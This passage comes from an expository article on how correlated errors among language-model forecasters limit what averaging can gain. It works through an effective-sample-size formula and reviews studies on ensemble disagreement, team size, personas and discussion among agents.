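Suppose that each of $K$ agents makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $\rho$. In the model used for those surveys, the shared part of the error then has variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and the average of the forecasts has an error variance of $\rho\sigma^2+(1-\rho)\sigma^2/K$, compared with $\sigma^2/K$ for independent agents. The $K$ agents are therefore worth

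$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, a result that survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. With $\rho=0.6$, ten agents are worth 10/6.4, or 1.6. A thousand would be worth 1.7, because the number can't exceed $1/\rho$.

The table shows what this does to a group of ten agents who each have a typical error of 10 percentage points.

| Correlation of errors | Ten agents are worth | Spread across agents | Typical error of the average |
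|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 8.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.3 points | 8.0 points |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.2 points | 9.5 points |

As the correlation rises, the spread narrows and the average becomes less accurate. Someone who ignored the correlation would divide the spread by $\sqrt{10}$ and, in the third row, expect the average to be off by 2 points instead of 8.

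### How strongly models' errors correlate

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so choosing better models does not make their errors independent. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this, since two good models that both gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

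These percentages can't go into the formula, because they are not correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* does report correlations for forecasts of events, and their average is the 0.77 mentioned earlier. It compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered Metaculus questions without news. Leaving out the 27% of questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data hardly changed the average. All three models also gave "Yes" too high a probability, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts still leaves a bias of 11 points.

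But 0.77 overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. The error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so their errors can be correlated even when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each event in a set has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each miss that figure by about 10 percentage points, in unrelated directions. The variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.01 for each forecaster's mistakes, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

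The Metaculus community's Brier score of 0.084 on these questions allows a rough correction for chance. If the models could have known what the community knew, chance accounts for at most 0.084 of their squared error. Subtracting this from the published figures leaves a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' avoidable errors, so the true value probably lies between 0.5 and 0.77. At 0.5, ten such models would be equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. The paper contrasts its 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in a crowd, a range taken from earlier research. A fair comparison would need individual human forecasts on the same questions, so that the people and the models were scored against the same outcomes.

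*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* shows how badly a group can do when its members' errors don't cancel. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the average forecast of fifteen models had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Its AUC was 0.498, no better than chance. A logistic regression fitted to 160 earlier questions combined the same forecasts and scored 0.241. It gave nine of the models negative weights, lowering its forecast when theirs rose. The size of a model's weight was related to how independent its errors were (rank correlation 0.48) and not to its accuracy (−0.08). With only fifteen models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance.

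*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question. It used 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five newer models, which all read the same news research. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the result by 1.7 points on Metaculus's baseline score, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because either could replace the other. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts were less like the others'.

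The study by Aitchison and colleagues is small, and they chose the best of 101 possible teams using the same questions they scored it on. They allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so their finding that the best team never relies on a single model partly results from that limit. They also measured the similarity of the forecasts rather than of their errors, and two forecasts can be similar because both are right.

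Combining forecasts also helps less than it could in other fields. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining forecasts from 28 models of the COVID-19 epidemic brought a 34% improvement, whereas unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have brought a 97% improvement.

### Thirty answers from one model

Runs of a single model share even more of their error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They used 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to *Fermi questions*, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. These questions have fixed answers, so chance outcomes can't inflate the correlation between errors. They measured errors in powers of ten.

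Across 529 questions, errors correlated at 0.906 between two runs of the same model and at 0.591 between runs of two different models. At these correlations, thirty runs of one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and thirty answers from different models would be equivalent to 1.65. Averaging thirty runs reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the runs had been unbiased on each question.

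On any one question, the runs behaved as independent draws, but they scattered around the wrong value. Their errors were correlated only across questions, because all the runs were too high on one question and too low on another. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the change at about one million, but this tendency explained only about 17% of the shared error.

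The study also changed the spread by raising the sampling temperature, which doesn't change the information a model has. For four of the models, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the spread from 0.10 to 0.44 powers of ten, but the error of a ten-run team changed by about 1% at most.

These models are small by current standards, and they answered with limited reasoning and no search. Agents that search separately can find different facts, which should lower the correlation. The 0.906 correlation therefore shouldn't be applied to a modern forecasting system, but it shows how little averaging helps when most of the error comes from the model the agents share.

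### The part of ignorance that disagreement can show

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) asked how much of a model's ignorance shows up as disagreement between separately trained models, and how this changes as models grow. They studied next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on.

A model's average log loss on this task has two parts. The *irreducible* loss would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The *reducible* loss comes from what the model fails to learn from the context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then split the reducible loss again, by pooling several models and measuring how far the loss falls:

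$$\underbrace{\bar L-E}_{\text{reducible loss}}=\underbrace{\bar L-L_{\text{pool}}}_{\text{visible}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{pool}}-E}_{\text{invisible}} .$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average loss of the individual models, $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of the pooled prediction, and $E$ is the irreducible loss. The main version of the pool averages the models' log probabilities, then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. The visible part is zero if all the models agree.

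Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, each with a true chance of 50%, so the irreducible loss is 0.693. One model gives the first token 80% and another gives it 20%. Each has an average loss of 0.916, of which 0.223 is reducible. Their pooled prediction is 50%, which removes the whole 0.223, so their disagreement reveals all of their ignorance. If both models instead give the first token 80%, each still has a reducible loss of 0.223, but pooling removes none of it, and there is no disagreement to reveal their ignorance.

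Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the visible part in 72 comparisons of public models, including the Pythia and Qwen families, and in 35 sets of small models that they trained themselves. To limit overlap with the public models' training data, they tested those models on web text from August 2026. In each family, the visible part fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters $N$,

$$\text{visible part}\propto N^{-\gamma},$$

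with $\gamma$ between 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part fell faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. For the Qwen models the exponents were 0.118 and 0.276, so a model ten times larger has 24% less visible loss and 47% less invisible loss.

As models grow, disagreement therefore shrinks but accounts for a larger share of their reducible loss, the part a better model could avoid. If disagreement accounted for 20% of that loss in a small Qwen model, it would account for about 26% in one ten times larger. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on the irreducible loss of real text, which has to be estimated. At some plausible estimates, the share grows only slightly.

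A second experiment tested what happens when models share part of their training. The researchers trained a model for a while, made copies, and let the copies continue with the remaining data in different orders. The share of the visible part that they lost, compared with fully separate models, was approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445},$$

where $b/T$ is the fraction of training the copies had in common. Sharing the first eighth of training costs about 34% of the visible part, and sharing half costs 63%. The visible part behaves like a variance, so a loss of 63% corresponds to a standard deviation about 39% smaller. Disagreement fell further when the copies changed only a small set of added weights, a cheap method called LoRA. It was then two to four times smaller than between copies that had updated all their weights from the same point.

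Penalizing similarity during training did not improve the pooled prediction. It made the models disagree more, but it also made each one worse, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

The exponents describe next-token predictions on text, not forecasts of events. Models that forecast events have usually been post-trained and usually search and reason before answering, so their errors could follow a different pattern. But in any group of forecasters, disagreement can reveal some kinds of ignorance and miss others.

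Repeated runs of one model share all of their training. Given the same text, they compute the same next-token probabilities (apart from small numerical differences), so the visible part in this sense is zero. Their forecasts differ only because of random draws and search results, and the spread shows how varied one model's arguments can be. That may be informative if the model tends to argue both ways on questions that really are open, but it is not a comparison of different models' knowledge.

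Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes a related problem, in which disagreement between separately trained networks collapses as the networks get larger. Kirsch proposes that a large network already acts like an average of many smaller ones. If each network were the average of 100 independent parts, the variance between networks would be a hundredth of the variance between parts, so the networks would agree closely even where the parts disagree. In experiments with image classifiers, Kirsch split large networks into different sub-networks and recovered some of the lost disagreement.

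Both studies find that disagreement falls as models get larger. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues add that the rest of the reducible loss falls faster than disagreement does, so lower disagreement between larger models may partly reflect better predictions. We can't tell how much from disagreement alone.

### Why adding bots can make a team worse

In the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, Metaculus tested how a team's accuracy depends on its size. It ranked the bots on questions that the professionals had not answered, then formed each team from the highest-ranked bots. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, but the results were too noisy to show which size was best. Scores declined beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50. The summer scores given earlier, −0.26 for the top ten bots and −12.08 for all 274, fit this pattern. Wilson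 adds that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten.

The bots joined in order of skill, so each larger team also had weaker members, and Metaculus suggests that this explains the decline. Shared errors can't explain it, because under the formula for the average's error variance, adding equally good agents never makes the average worse, however strongly their errors correlate. Shared errors could explain why scores hardly changed between two and ten bots, though falling skill would have a similar effect.

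The two effects also make each other worse. Suppose a team averages the forecasts of ten bots with equal typical errors and adds an eleventh that is less accurate. If all the errors are independent, the newcomer improves the average as long as its typical error is less than 45% larger than the others'. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the newcomer does harm once its typical error is more than 3% larger. There is little noise left to cancel, so almost any loss of skill outweighs the benefit of another opinion. (FutureEval uses medians for yes/no questions and a logarithmic score, so these thresholds are only illustrative.)

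Whether a team's accuracy depends more on its members' skill or their independence varies with how much the available models differ in accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models differed widely. Across their five-model teams, a team's error correlated at 0.98 with its members' average error but at only −0.10 with how correlated the members' errors were. No mixed team was significantly better than a team of repeated runs of the best model. Among five models of similar accuracy, however, mixing reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of the models. The models that Aitchison and colleagues tested also had similar accuracy, which helps explain why Grok 4, whose forecasts were less like the others', was so valuable.

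Tournament organizers could separate the two effects by randomly drawing teams of different sizes from bots of similar skill. Any remaining limit on the benefit of adding bots would then come from shared errors.

### The dispute over "epistemic"

Researchers also disagree about whether "epistemic uncertainty" means the spread. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this disagreement with a learner that has narrowed the chance of an event to either 0% or 100%. For example, a forecaster may know that two companies have either already signed a merger agreement in secret or abandoned the talks for good.

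One school defines epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the possibilities that remain. By this definition, the forecaster's uncertainty is at its maximum, because the two possibilities contradict each other completely. A second school defines it by how many possibilities remain. The forecaster has ruled out every chance except 0 and 100%, so the uncertainty is close to its minimum. It would be highest if every chance from 0 to 100% were still equally plausible. A third school defines it as distance from known data, so it depends on how many similar mergers the forecaster has seen.

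The standard deviation across agents fits the first school's definition. If the agents represented the remaining possibilities, it would be 50 points when only 0% and 100% were left, but 29 points when every probability from 0% to 100% was equally plausible. The second school would rank these two cases in the opposite order. Under the third definition, an unprecedented event would count as uncertain even if all the agents agreed on 5%, when the spread would be zero. But the unread inflation report might not count as uncertain, since inflation reports are common and there is plenty of data on them.

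Researchers also define "aleatoric" in different ways. Some use it for the error that the best model of a given type would still make with unlimited data, and others only for error that no model could remove. If a language model is too small to learn a pattern, the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric by the first definition and epistemic by the second. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the second when they say that an ensemble of small models misses part of its epistemic uncertainty. Under the first definition, that part would be aleatoric.

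The measures can also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so the two estimates may rank cases in almost the same order. For a yes/no forecast, it is clearer to report the average and the spread separately and to state which agents and runs the spread covers.

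### What a wide spread can prove

The best argument for using the spread is that agents who disagree can't all be right. The variance identity used earlier for averaging still holds if we replace the outcome with the best forecast the available evidence supports, so the agents' typical distance from that forecast is at least as large as their spread. If five models answer 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, their spread is 28 points, and we can tell without knowing the outcome that they are typically at least 28 points from the best forecast. But a narrow spread doesn't limit how far they can be from it, because all five models could answer 50% when the evidence supports 90%.

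A wide spread therefore means that individual forecasts are unreliable, though their average may still be right. The cause of the disagreement is worth looking for, because the agents may have found different facts or interpreted the question differently, and both can be checked before the event.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence for disagreement as a measure. They found that disagreement was larger for tokens that were hard to predict, and that it could be several times larger on specialised text, such as chess games and chemical notation, than on ordinary text. In the larger public models, disagreement also ranked contexts by their estimated reducible loss better than the entropy of a single model's prediction did. They estimated that loss by comparing each model with a reference model, which was usually larger and sometimes from the same family. This comparison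 misses any mistake that the reference model also makes, so the test may favour disagreement.

This evidence is about models trained separately, or at least different versions of a model. It supports comparing several models of similar skill more than sampling one model ten times.

### Personas, sources and discussion

Developers often give agents different roles to make them more independent. Roles can easily change the spread of their forecasts, but they improve the average forecast only if they also change the agents' shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent in a five-model team a different method for breaking a problem into parts. The team's error fell by 4.6%, and so did the shared part of the error, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompt experiments.

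*I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026) is a much smaller study that compared five agents with different roles and information to five identical ones. The mixed team appeared to forecast better, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.0275. But Jozefiak had made up a base rate that was wrong by a factor of 15. Although the agents did reason differently, a well-chosen constant forecast did as well as either team.

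Giving agents different sources is more likely to reduce shared error, because each agent can then have facts the others lack. The sources must be independent, since ten articles based on one news agency's report will repeat any mistake in it. Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search setups, and found no clear difference in accuracy. That comparison doesn't show whether the bots made different errors, which is what matters when combining their forecasts. Testing this would require comparing the average forecast of bots using different search providers with the average of the same number of runs using one provider.

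Discussion can reduce the spread among agents without reducing the error they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of five agents, all using the same model, see one another's answers and revise their own twice. The spread within teams fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents gave the same number on half or more of the questions. The shared error stayed at 2.64 powers of ten.

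The team's error fell slightly, from 2.25 to 2.23 powers of ten. But in a second set of experiments, agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much, and their spread nearly doubled. So the small gain seems to come from having another attempt, while the agreement comes from seeing the other answers. Because of a software fault, some agents saw a misread version of a teammate's answer, but leaving out the affected teams did not change these results.

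Discussion might help forecasting agents more if one of them had found a fact the others missed. Even then, the spread of their forecasts afterward mostly shows how far the agents have persuaded or copied one another. Anyone who wants to use the spread as a sign of uncertainty should record each agent's forecast before it sees the others'.
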